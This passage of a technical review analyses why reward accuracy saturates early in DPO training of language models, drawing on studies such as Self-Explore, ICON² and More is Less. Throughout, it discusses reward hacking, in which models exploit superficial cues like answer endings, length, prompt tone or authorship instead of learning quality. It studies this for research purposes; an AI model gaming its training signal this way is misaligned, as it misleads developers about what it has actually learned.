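Hwang and colleagues connect this narrowing with the reward accuracy curve. They suggest, only as a possibility, that self-training explores "a confined solution space, which may not effectively extend to a broader question space". Sampling a hundred solutions per question gives the model many correct and incorrect solutions to the same few thousand problems, but no new problems. The model might then become very confident in patterns that suit those problems, with little benefit for others. Hwang and colleagues also suspect a link with over-optimisation, where a training measure keeps rising while quality falls.

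The idea is reasonable, but the experiments do not show whether saturation is linked to diversity or test accuracy. Every DPO run in the reward accuracy plot saturated, so there is no unsaturated run for comparison. The models without preference training are a poor substitute because they differ from the DPO models in much more than whether reward accuracy reached one. On test problems that none of the models had trained on, step-level training made solutions less varied but raised single-answer accuracy, so part of what the model learnt did carry over to new problems.

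### Did different models write the two answers?

Hwang and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the quick rise. One is that the chosen answers were closer to the model being trained, because the reference model wrote them while the generator wrote the rejected ones.

This explanation conflicts with the paper's own account of the whole-solution pairs. The generator wrote both the chosen solutions, which come from the reference model's training set, and the wrong ones. The explanation fits the step-level pairs better, because the reference model wrote their correct continuations. But when the first step is the pit, the pair uses an original solution from the generator instead. This was probably common on MATH with Mistral, where the first pit came at about the second step on average. Since reward accuracy reached one with both kinds of pair, a difference in authorship can't be the whole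 reason.

A weaker version of the explanation is still possible. The reference model had already trained on the correct solutions and not on the wrong ones. All margins begin at zero, so this gives the chosen answers no initial advantage, but DPO might quickly find the direction in which the earlier training had moved the model. Moving further in that direction would raise the probability of the chosen answers as a group, so the earlier training would act as a cue shared across pairs. This is an inference that Hwang and colleagues did not test.

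Self-Explore includes a smaller experiment, with Mistral on GSM8K, that could have tested the original explanation. It varied which model wrote the correct continuations. When the generator wrote them, both sides of every pair came from the same model, and test accuracy was 67.70, against 68.46 when the reference model wrote them. The paper doesn't report reward accuracy for either run, so we can't tell whether it saturated equally fast in both, which would mean that authorship hardly matters.

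### Too few questions?

Their other explanation is that the number of questions is limited, so the model can quickly learn which answers are preferred and may overfit. Hwang and colleagues publish the number of pairs and the share of training questions with at least one pair, from which one can calculate how often questions recur.

| Model | GSM8K questions with pairs | GSM8K pairs per question | MATH questions with pairs | MATH pairs per question |
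|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6,885 | 8.2 | 5,509 | 5.7 |
| Llemma-7B | 6,810 | 5.4 | 5,517 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 6,692 | 5.8 | 6,169 | 6.4 |

So DeepSeek-Math was trained on a typical question about six times in each pass, and it could have scored well on later pairs by memorising the correct answer from an earlier one. Whether this explains the curve depends on when reward accuracy reached one. Suppose each question has six pairs and the pairs come in random order. A tenth of the way through the first pass, after about 120 updates, 59 per cent of the incoming pairs would belong to questions not yet used in DPO. If reward accuracy were already near one by then, memorised answers could not be the main cause. If it came near one only at the end of the pass, they could be, because almost every incoming pair would follow an earlier one on the same question. Hwang and colleagues write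 only that the rise came quickly, in the early stages.

In the smaller Mistral experiment, the 5,800 pairs contain each question only once. Step-level training on them gave a test accuracy of 68.46, compared with 70.96 for the full set of 56,283 pairs. The full set has nearly ten times as many pairs but not many more questions, and it improved accuracy by 2.5 points. This is consistent with extra solutions to the same questions having diminishing value, but a fair test would also need a run with ten times as many questions.

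Hwang and colleagues do not report two measurements that would have settled much of this. The first is reward accuracy on pairs from questions kept out of training. The second is reward accuracy in runs with different numbers of questions but the same number of pairs. If having few questions causes early saturation, accuracy should rise more slowly in the runs with more questions.

### An ending that only the chosen answers have

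The concluding sentence of each solution may be another cue, though Hwang and colleagues do not discuss it as a cause of saturation. At first they left this sentence in both solutions, so one solution in a pair ended with "The answer is X" and the other with "The answer is Y". Performance fell markedly, and the models often worked through a problem and then gave a final answer unrelated to the preceding steps. This looks like a fairly pure case of reward exploitation, since the final statement always differs within a pair and a model can change it without reasoning any better. However, Hwang and colleagues do not show reward accuracy for these early runs.

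To fix the problem, Self-Explore removed the concluding sentence and the end token, which marks where an answer stops, from the rejected solutions but kept them in the chosen ones. If DPO makes the model more likely to conclude, the implicit reward of every chosen solution rises, and no rejected solution gets the same benefit. If training raises the probability of an end token from 0.99 to 0.999, the margin grows by only 0.0009 at a beta of 0.1, but that is enough for the pair to count as correct if nothing outweighs it. The decision to stop reasoning and state a result has more room to become likely. If its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the margin grows by about 0.012.

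The choice of wrong solutions may have added length as a second cue. The edit distance between two texts with little in common is roughly the length of the longer one, so a rule that picks the most distant wrong solution will tend to pick long ones. Making long solutions less likely would then raise many margins at once. Both cues would push a model towards stopping early. In one example of this from Hwang and colleagues, the whole-solution model gives its answer after adding up the cost of 240 films, leaving out the cost of 200 films in series and 160 older ones. A single example is weak evidence, and the step-level model finishes the same problem correctly.

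The difference in endings is even greater in the step-level pairs, where the chosen continuation runs all the way to the answer and the rejected one is a single step. Reward accuracy also reached one in that run, which got the better test score. If the difference in endings caused this in both runs, it was at worst a harmless shortcut in the better one. One could test this by cutting the endings from the chosen solutions too and seeing whether reward accuracy rises more slowly.

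### How a small preference for one method becomes a habit

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) attribute the narrowing of a model's output during preference training to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When beta is small, the model that best satisfies the DPO objective greatly exaggerates a modest preference. If 80 per cent of people prefer one of two answers that are equally probable under the reference model, and beta is 0.1, the optimal model gives the preferred answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

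They apply this to a geometry problem for which 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40 per cent use coordinates. If these shares are treated as a 60 to 40 preference and the starting model uses both methods equally often, the optimal model at a beta of 0.1 uses constructions 98.3 per cent of the time. The chance that eight attempts include at least one solution with coordinates falls from 99.6 per cent to about 13 per cent. If the problem can only be solved with coordinates, the model will usually fail all eight times.

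With an answer key, the effect has to be more indirect, because DPO never compares two correct solutions. But a method that works more often than another will appear more often among chosen than among rejected solutions. This makes it a shared cue that is useful overall but hurts on problems that need the other method. The calculation also describes the end point of training, which a run of a few passes over the data may not reach. Slocum and colleagues propose a variant of DPO that controls diversity separately, and report that models trained with it solve more difficult maths problems when given several attempts.

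### Does the model lose solutions it once had?

A few months after Self-Explore, Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, asked whether repeated self-training teaches a model to solve new problems. They trained over several rounds, each time on fresh samples from the latest model. Later versions of Mistral-7B solved test problems that the starting model had missed, but the starting model solved nearly all of these problems when given up to 64 attempts. They concluded that training had mostly made the model better at selecting among solutions it could already produce. The result is weak evidence for one of their four tests, the multiple-choice CommonsenseQA, because 64 guesses would nearly always include the right option, but it is more convincing for maths and programming.

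Diversity fell for both correct and wrong solutions, under repeated supervised training on correct solutions as well as repeated DPO. DPO preserved slightly more diversity on the measure of meaning. Supervised training uses no pairs or margins, so diversity can fall without reward accuracy saturating. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a similar narrowing under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores groups of sampled answers instead of pairs. Among eight solutions to each of 100 MATH problems, 83.3 per cent of the answers were duplicates after GRPO, against 58.3 per cent when the researchers sampled the model more cautiously without GRPO training. Higher accuracy also produces duplicates, but GRPO's advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that diversity fell too.

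Results in *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) suggest that a model's wording can become less varied without reducing the number of problems it can solve. Qin, Liu and Liu ran up to six rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B's own solutions to GSM8K and MATH. In ordinary training, diversity fell each round. The diversity of correct solutions fell most on easy questions, dropping by 43.8 per cent where the model had been right at least 80 per cent of the time, compared with 19.7 per cent on the hardest questions. Single-answer accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH, while the share of problems solved in at least one of 50 attempts stayed stable.

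Qin and colleagues then kept the samples from all earlier rounds and chose varied solutions for the pairs. On GSM8K, with 50 samples per question, this raised the variety of wording in correct solutions by 45 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 71.8 to 72.2 per cent for single answers and from 97.5 to 97.2 per cent over 50 attempts. On MATH, accuracy over 50 attempts fell from 60.6 to 58.6 per cent. A model can thus regain much of its variety of wording without solving more problems, which suggests that measures of wording are a poor guide to the decline that pass@k would measure. The training loss also included a term that keeps chosen solutions probable, so plain DPO might have led to lower accuracy over many attempts.

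In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled eight solutions to each MATH training question, picked one correct and one wrong at random, and ran a single round of DPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved before and after.

| Test | One answer | Majority vote of 8 | Any of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
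| GSM8K | 86.4 → 89.8 | 92.1 → 93.5 | 97.2 → 97.3 |
| MATH-500 | 64.2 → 74.2 | 74.6 → 78.2 | 87.8 → 87.6 |
| Gaokao 2023 (English) | 55.6 → 62.9 | 61.3 → 67.3 | 76.6 → 76.9 |
| Minerva Math | 20.6 → 25.0 | 18.4 → 24.6 | 35.3 → 41.2 |

On MATH-500, a single answer after training was about as reliable as a vote among eight answers before it. Pass@8 stayed flat on three of the tests and rose on Minerva Math, so there is no sign that the model lost solutions, though eight attempts are too few to detect the loss of rare ones. A further experiment ran for three rounds and used a reward model to help pick the pairs. The accuracy of a majority vote over 256 samples on MATH-500 rose from 79.2 to 82.2 per cent in the first round, then fell to 81.4 by the third. Single-answer accuracy kept rising, from 71.8 per cent after the first round to 75.0 after the third, so the gain from voting shrank from 15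 points before training to 6.4 at the end.

Newer results from formal reasoning are also evidence against a large loss. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with the supervised training stage on problems whose solutions a program can check. Both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the supervised version solved another 8. DPO mainly made the model succeed more consistently across attempts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on a model's own solutions.

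### From old questions to new ones

The hypothesis of a confined solution space concerns questions unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues tested it by training on GSM8K and evaluating on the algebra problems in MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Repeated DPO improved overall accuracy, whereas repeated supervised training reduced it. But the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened under DPO, and they concluded that the model got better at simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The wider gap alone is not enough to establish this, because the gap can widen even when the model improves on both levels, as it would if accuracy rose from 40 to 60 per cent on the easiest and from 10 to 12 per cent on the hardest.

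Whether DPO helps may depend more on how often the starting model is right. Wu and colleagues found that methods that included DPO did best when more than half of the starting model's samples were correct, and supervised training did best below that, with one exception among twelve combinations of model and task. The DeepSeek-Math results fit this rule, since whole-solution DPO added almost nothing on MATH, where about a third of the model's samples were correct. Tu and colleagues likewise saw large gains with Qwen2.5-7B and hardly any with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score rose from 25.4 to 25.7.

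Tu and colleagues also reused a limited set of questions, training a maths version of Qwen2.5 for six rounds on the same 8,000 MATH problems. They raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds to get more varied solutions, because progress had nearly stopped. Accuracy rose from 64.0 to 68.5 per cent on a Chinese maths test and from 58.3 to 59.3 per cent on science and other technical questions, so training on one set of questions did not prevent some improvement elsewhere. They do not report reward accuracy, so we cannot tell from their results whether a model generalises worse when its reward accuracy reaches one early.

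## Good and bad answers written under opposite system prompts

Self-Explore has no unsaturated run for comparison, but Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) include some in *ICON²*. They trained the same models on two kinds of self-generated pairs. Reward accuracy reached 0.99 within 150 updates on one kind and stayed below 0.9 on the other, and only the runs that stayed below 0.9 produced better answers. They conclude that rapid saturation is a common sign of reward hacking, another name for reward exploitation.

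### Two ways to write a pair

Both kinds of pair need only a question and two answers, with no grading. In ICON², a chat model also writes the questions. When given only the template text that normally precedes a user's message, the model continues by writing a message. Chen and colleagues collected a million questions this way, kept 100,000 and used 98,000 for training.

The simpler method uses system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. The model answers each question once as "a helpful assistant" and once as "an unhelpful assistant". The first answer is labeled chosen and the second rejected, whatever their actual quality. DPO then trains the model on the question and the two answers, without the system prompts.

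The other method steers the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Chen and colleagues ran 1,024 questions through the model twice, once with a positive system prompt and once with a negative one. At every layer, they recorded the activations for the last token, which can draw on the whole input, and subtracted the negative activations from the positive ones. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in each layer along which these differences varied most. To make the model produce the chosen answer, they added 0.1 times this direction to the activations of every token in layers 10 to 20. For the rejected answer, they subtracted 0.05 times the direction. The model wrote both answers without either system prompt.

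Steering therefore also depends on opposite prompts, but it takes a single direction from them and applies it in small amounts. Because it adds the same direction to every chosen answer, it also creates a shared cue, though apparently a much weaker one.

### Reward accuracy and test scores

The models were Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, both already trained on 200,000 ordinary conversations. DPO ran for one pass over the pairs, with beta set to 0.1 and 128 pairs per update.

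| Model and pairs | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, opposite prompts | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama3, steering | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2, opposite prompts | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2, steering | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Memorising cannot explain the fast curves, because the model made only one pass through the data. Unlike in Self-Explore, each question came up only once, apart from barely reworded duplicates. At step 100 the model had seen 12,800 pairs, and its reward accuracy on new pairs was 97 or 98 per cent.

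Chen and colleagues then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 prompts with those of the model being tested. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers.

| Win rate (%) | Before DPO | Opposite prompts | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, length-controlled | 5.59 | 5.90 | 16.07 |
| Llama3, raw | 3.11 | 3.60 | 10.12 |
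| Qwen2, length-controlled | 9.95 | 9.75 | 17.24 |
| Qwen2, raw | 4.53 | 5.84 | 11.74 |

Training on the opposite-prompt pairs barely changed the length-controlled win rate. Llama3 gained 0.31 points, equivalent to two or three of the 805 prompts. Steering nearly tripled Llama3's win rate and raised Qwen2's by about 7 points.

### What a model can learn from opposite prompts

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to superficial features that the prompts produce in the answers. A model told to be helpful may add phrases like "I'm happy to help!", and one told to be unhelpful may be curt or negative. A model trained by DPO can then learn the tone, length and wording that go with each prompt without learning what makes an answer useful.

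A single phrase would not be enough to produce these curves. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well one feature predicts the label when chosen and rejected answers come from two fixed sources. Their sources are two different models, but the derivation works equally well for one model under two prompts. If the feature occurs in a share p_c of chosen answers and p_r of rejected ones, and the two answers are sampled independently, then guessing from that feature alone is right with probability

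$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If a polite opening appears in 60 per cent of the helpful answers and 5 per cent of the unhelpful ones, telling them apart by that opening alone gives an accuracy of 77.5 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, the two shares would have to differ by 98 percentage points.

Many small differences between answers can together identify the prompt, even when no single phrase does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token's log-probability is on average 0.1 higher under the correct prompt than under the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One token then identifies the prompt only 58 per cent of the time. Over 200 independent tokens, the total difference averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 7, which identifies the prompt 99.8 per cent of the time. A model that learns to write as if it always had the positive prompt would learn all these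 small differences at once.

There is also reason to doubt that 99 per cent of the chosen answers were better. In *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote answers after opposite prefixes, and GPT-4 judged a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4 preferred the supposedly good answer in 75.5 per cent of them, and a smaller reward model did so in 56.5 per cent. If the labels in ICON² were about as noisy, a model that ranked answers purely by quality, as GPT-4 judges it, would have a reward accuracy of around 75 per cent. An accuracy of 99 per cent would then mean that the model was recognising the prompt behind each answer. This is the best argument for Chen and colleagues' reading, but it combines figures from different models and prompts. They could test it by having a judge compare the opposite-prompt pairs from their own experiment.

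### Other reasons why the scores stayed flat

A model can learn a real difference in quality, rather than a superficial cue, and still not improve. Suppose it would normally give a deliberately unhelpful answer once in 10,000 attempts. At a beta of 0.1, making that answer 100 times rarer adds 0.46 to the margin but changes almost none of the answers that users see. Reward accuracy would then saturate because the rejected answers are obviously bad, but training would be useless because the model hardly ever wrote such answers.

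The chosen answers may also have been no better than the models' usual ones. The models had already trained on 200,000 conversations with an assistant, so telling them to be helpful may have changed little. Steering may have produced better chosen answers. Chen and colleagues found that the strength of positive steering affected the final result more than that of negative steering, and they stress the importance of good chosen answers. They scored the steered answers with a reward model but give no scores for the opposite-prompt answers, so readers can't compare the quality of the two sets.

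After training on opposite prompts, Qwen2's raw win rate rose by 1.3 points while its length-controlled rate fell by 0.2. This is a weak hint of a length cue, because the same pattern would appear if its answers had become longer but no better. However, the raw gain corresponds to only 10 or 11 prompts, and Llama3 does not show this pattern.

A direct test would remove the supposed cues by keeping only opposite-prompt pairs of similar length and cutting the stock phrases, then check whether reward accuracy rose more slowly and the win rate improved. Another test could combine steered chosen answers with rejected answers from the negative prompt. If reward accuracy still saturated but the win rate rose, the chosen answers would be the more likely cause of the flat scores. Chen and colleagues ran neither experiment. Even a plausible cue may not matter. When *More is Less* (2025) matched chosen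 and rejected answers for relevance in a study of safety training, the models remained about as easy to attack.

Early saturation therefore has a mixed record as a warning sign. In ICON², the two runs that failed were the ones that saturated early. In Self-Explore, the step-level runs also saturated early, but they clearly improved test accuracy. Chen and colleagues also compared steering with a more common method, in which the model writes five answers under the same prompt and a reward model picks the chosen and the rejected one. This method's length-controlled win rates were 16.52 for Llama3 and 17.24 for Qwen2, practically the same as with steering. Its reward accuracy curve would have been a useful further test, but Chen and colleagues report curves only for the other two methods.

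### How strongly to steer

The comparison between prompts and steering also changes both the method and the size of the difference between the answers. Steering lets researchers vary that size while keeping the method fixed. Chen and colleagues kept the steering strength for chosen answers at 0.1, varied the strength for rejected ones, and scored the answers to 20,000 questions with a reward model. They also report an average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, apparently for models trained on the resulting pairs.

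| Strength for rejected answers | Mean reward of rejected answers | Pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher | Average on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.01 | 17.23 | 87.2% | 75.4 |
| -0.03 | 17.19 | 89.8% | 76.3 |
| -0.05 | 17.16 | 93.5% | 76.9 |
| -0.1 | 16.21 | 94.8% | 74.8 |
| -0.3 | 15.21 | 99.2% | 71.5 |
| -0.5 | 14.45 | 99.8% | 68.8 |

The chosen answers had a mean reward of 17.62, so the gap grows from 0.4 in the first row to 3.2 in the last. As it widens, the reward model ranks more of the pairs as labelled, until it ranks nearly all of them that way. Chen and colleagues chose -0.05 because they wanted the smallest gap that still put more than 90 per cent of pairs in the right order. They argue that a large gap makes the answers trivial to tell apart, so the model no longer has to learn finer distinctions.

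The test scores partly support this. They rise as the share of correctly ordered pairs grows from 87 to 93.5 per cent, so making pairs easier to separate helps at first, probably because fewer labels are wrong. Between -0.05 and -0.1, the test score then drops by 2.2 points and the gap triples, but the share of correctly ordered pairs hardly changes, so ease of separation alone doesn't explain the drop. Strong steering also adds noise to the activations, as Chen and colleagues note, and may produce garbled rejected answers from which the model learns little.

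The percentages in the table come from a separate reward model and are not the reward accuracy of a model in training. A DPO run on pairs steered at -0.5 would show whether steering also makes reward accuracy saturate within 150 steps. If it did, the contrast in the curves would be due to the size of the difference rather than to anything specific to prompts.

### Gains from opposite prompts in other experiments

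The idea of labelling answers by the prompt that produced them goes back to *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023). To limit unintended cues, the paper recommends wording the two prompts as similarly as possible except for the desired quality, for instance by changing only "harmless" to "harmful". Its method trains a separate preference model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning. With pairs written by LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 82.8 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 90.7 per cent for helpfulness. Human raters also preferred the trained model's answers.

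Yang and colleagues also had LLaMA-7B relabel the same pairs by grading the answers. GPT-4 preferred the models trained on the original labels to those trained on the new ones in about 86 per cent of comparisons on both qualities. So for a weak model, the prompts gave better labels than the model's own grading. When LLaMA-30B wrote and graded the answers, this advantage almost disappeared.

These gains don't contradict ICON², because LLaMA-7B had no training as an assistant and had far more to gain from imitating its own behaviour under a good prompt. Wang and colleagues provide a closer comparison, since they used DPO and started from a chat model, Yi-6B-Chat. Pairs made with opposite prefixes raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.8 to 16.9. A larger model, Yi-34B-Chat, wrote both answers, but the contrast between them evidently mattered, because supervised training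 on the chosen answers alone lowered the win rate to 10.3. Training on the pairs also slightly lowered the model's score on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark and made the model markedly less harmless.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, come closest to the set-up in ICON², because the model being trained writes both answers. They add a score R for each pair of answers a₁ and a₂ to a question q, written under a positive prompt p₊ and a negative prompt p₋:

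$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}$$

This has the form of a DPO margin with beta at 1, with the model under the positive prompt in place of the trained model and the model under the negative prompt in place of the reference model. A positive R means that the first answer fits the positive prompt better than the second does. Most pairs had a positive R before any training, so the model's probabilities already indicated which prompt had produced which answer. Liu and colleagues then changed the DPO loss to require a larger margin for pairs with a higher R. On a set of safety questions, GPT-4 preferred the trained Llama2-7B to the original in 55 per cent of comparisons and the original in 8 per cent. The trained model also beat the original under the positive prompt, by 47 to 18 per cent, so training improved the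 model more than the prompt alone did.

They also checked how well the sign of R predicts which answer is better. For Llama2-7B, it matched GPT-4's choice in 77.4 per cent of the model's own opposite-prompt pairs, but in only 53.8 per cent of pairs from an existing safety dataset, which is close to chance. However, DPO can teach a model more than R measures. After training on opposite-prefix pairs, Wang and colleagues' model had a reward accuracy of 62.3 per cent on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose labels don't depend on prefixes. A model trained on UltraFeedback's own labels reached 68.7 per cent.

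## Chosen and rejected answers written by different models

Answers written by different models differ in recognisable ways, as do answers written under opposite prompts. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the model being trained can get positive margins by learning to tell which model wrote each answer. Researchers have tested this by changing which models write the answers while keeping the questions fixed.

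### Seven sources of pairs

*More is Less* compared seven ways of obtaining the two answers in each DPO pair. It used six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It first trained each model on 100,000 ordinary examples, half of them about safety, and then ran DPO for three passes over 10,000 pairs, with beta at 0.1.

In the safety test, each trained model replied to 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded the replies from one to five. The table shows the share of each model's replies that got the worst grade and the model's average score on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

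| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, general | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 58% | 66% | 63% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 50% | 56% | 68% | 63% |
| Preferred answer in a public dataset | Model's own | 64% | 57% | 68% | 63% |
| Preferred answer in a public dataset | Other answer in the dataset | 27% | 58% | 41% | 63% |
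| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | 26% | 58% | 40% | 63% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 30% | 58% | 39% | 63% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 58% | 29% | 63% |

In the last three rows, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. For all six models, training on pairs written entirely by the model being trained gave the lowest share of harmful replies. Repeating the experiment with questions from another safety dataset gave consistent results.

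GPT-4o judged strictly, giving the worst grade in the paper's printed examples to vague replies with nothing usable in them, so the figures measure failure to refuse more than harm. A second measure, based on keywords, gives a less clear ranking. The pool of eleven models did as well as or better than the model's own answers in all six cases on this measure, but GPT-4o's answers still did worse than the model's own in five.

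The general scores come from separate training runs on pairs made from general questions, not from the models that answered the harmful requests. Individual test scores can also differ even when the averages match. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, one Mistral model scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 50 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. When both the chosen and rejected answers were its own, it scored 43 per cent on MMLU and 39 per cent on TruthfulQA. The overall average was 50 per cent both times.

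### A loss near zero

The researchers show the training loss for two of the seven methods. When each pair combined an answer from GPT-4o with one from the model being trained, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. When both answers came from the model itself, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. The researchers interpret the rapid drop as reward hacking, because the model fitted the pairs so easily but failed the safety test.

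They do not show reward accuracy, but a low loss sets a lower bound on it. A pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least 0.693. If the average loss is 0.05, at most 0.05/0.693 of the pairs, or about 7 per cent, can have such a margin, so reward accuracy must be at least about 93 per cent. The runs with GPT-4o's answers had therefore almost certainly saturated.

A high loss doesn't imply low reward accuracy, since small positive margins barely lower the loss. The loss curve therefore can't rule out that accuracy also reached one in the runs on self-generated pairs, but it does show that such pairs don't always produce large margins immediately.

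### Telling the answers apart with a linear classifier

The researchers trained a linear classifier to test how easily the two kinds of answer can be told apart. Such a classifier turns each answer into a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, and compares the sum with a threshold. It can only use differences that point in the same direction across most of the data, so it is a reasonable test for a shared cue, although DPO may pick up a different one.

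For pairs that combined a GPT-4o answer with one of the model's own, the classifier scored nearly all chosen answers close to one and nearly all rejected answers close to zero. The scores for self-generated pairs overlapped much more. When the researchers plotted the classifier's loss against the share of harmful replies for all six models, the safest models were those trained on moderately separable pairs. The researchers suggest that pairs that are very easy to separate let a model learn style instead of safety, while very hard pairs may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels.

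This explanation fits the plot, but so do others. Every model got its best result from self-generated pairs, so anything else special about those pairs, such as a reward model's check on the labels, could also explain the pattern. Isolating the effect of separability would require varying it within a single method, for instance by dropping the self-generated pairs that are easiest to classify.

### Three cues that did not explain it

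To find the cue, the researchers removed three possible cues, one at a time, from pairs that set a dataset's preferred answer against the model's own. With these pairs, the share of harmful replies had been 51 per cent.

| Change to the pairs | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols removed | 60% |
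| Only pairs with equal relevance scores from GPT-4 | 53% |

None of these changes helped much, and the cue remains unidentified. With only 100 requests, the difference between two runs has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so even the rise to 60 per cent may be due to chance.

However, the controls are weak evidence that length and format play no part. Answers from different models differ in many ways at once, so the model being trained can use other cues when one is removed. Matching average lengths also leaves length differences within individual pairs. Measuring whether the loss fell more slowly after each change would be a more direct check, but the experiment did not include it. If the loss still collapsed within a few steps, the change would not have removed the cue the model was using.

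### The author as the reward

Why author cues are so powerful follows from a theorem by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Let π_c be the distribution of chosen answers to a question and π_r the distribution of rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

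This has the same form as the exact solution of the original objective, with log(π_c/π_r) in place of the reward. It holds whether or not the labels reflect anyone's preference. If GPT-4o writes all the chosen answers and the model writes all the rejected ones, the reward of an answer is the log of how many times more likely GPT-4o is to write it than the model is. If beta is 0.1 and GPT-4o writes an answer twice as often as the model does, that answer's probability is multiplied by 2^10, or 1,024, relative to an answer that both write equally often.

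Suppose instead that one model writes both answers, giving answer y with probability π(y), and that a grader marks y as good with probability p(y). The chosen answers then have a distribution proportional to π(y)p(y), and the rejected ones a distribution proportional to π(y)(1 - p(y)). In the ratio of the two distributions, π(y) cancels, which leaves the odds p(y)/(1 - p(y)) up to a constant. π(y) also cancels if a reward model picks the best and worst of several samples. With unlimited data, DPO would therefore learn the grader's preferences, including its biases, but nothing about authorship. With limited data, the model can still rely on length or any other feature that correlates with good grades.

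Pan and colleagues also studied a version of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. With a small beta, this is close to ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers. Each update pushes down the probability of a rejected answer, but these pushes cancel when averaged over the model's own samples, because its probabilities must add up to one. Only the push towards the chosen answers remains. In their experiment on UltraFeedback questions, this version had a length-controlled win rate of 37.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 per cent for supervised training and 12.7 per cent for the starting model.

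The same cancellation applies, on average, to the first step of ordinary DPO if the rejected answers are plain samples from the starting model. Early saturation in such a run may therefore show little more than that the model has begun to imitate the model that wrote the chosen answers. Such imitation can help. It roughly tripled the win rate for Pan and colleagues because the chosen answers were good. Whether it counts as reward exploitation depends on whether the imitated model has the quality that the developer wants.

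### Labels that nobody checked

In *More is Less*, the pairs in the first three rows of the table have another weakness, because the researchers marked an answer as chosen based on its source, without checking that it was safer than the model's own. A reward model labeled the self-generated pairs. The comparison therefore changes both who wrote the answers and the quality of the labels.

Two rows of the table share the same chosen answers, taken from the dataset, and differ only in the rejected ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 27 per cent of the requests when the rejected answers also came from the dataset, and to 64 per cent when they came from the model itself. Across the six models, this change raised the rate of harmful replies by 27 to 37 percentage points. The quality of the chosen answers can't explain the increase, since they were identical.

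A cue to which model wrote each answer would explain the increase, but so would wrong labels. People had compared the dataset's preferred answer only with the other answer in the dataset, not with the model's own replies. The model had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so many of its replies may have been refusals, and DPO would then have taught it to refuse less. GPT-4o's answers are less likely to be unsafe, but if both answers are refusals, DPO makes the model's own way of refusing less likely, and some of that probability may go to compliance.

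The researchers describe a variant that would help separate the two explanations, in which GPT-4o and the model both write answers and a reward model chooses between them. Their full table of safety scores has no results for this variant. It also has no scores for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer. The pool of eleven models, which included GPT-4o and had labels from a reward model, did much better than GPT-4o's unchecked answers but still worse than the self-generated pairs. Unchecked labels are therefore unlikely to fully explain the difference.

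### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs written by different models can work very well, which weakens the case against mixed authorship. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even when both are worse than what it would write itself. DPO on such a pair would then improve the model, even though supervised training on the better answer would make it worse.

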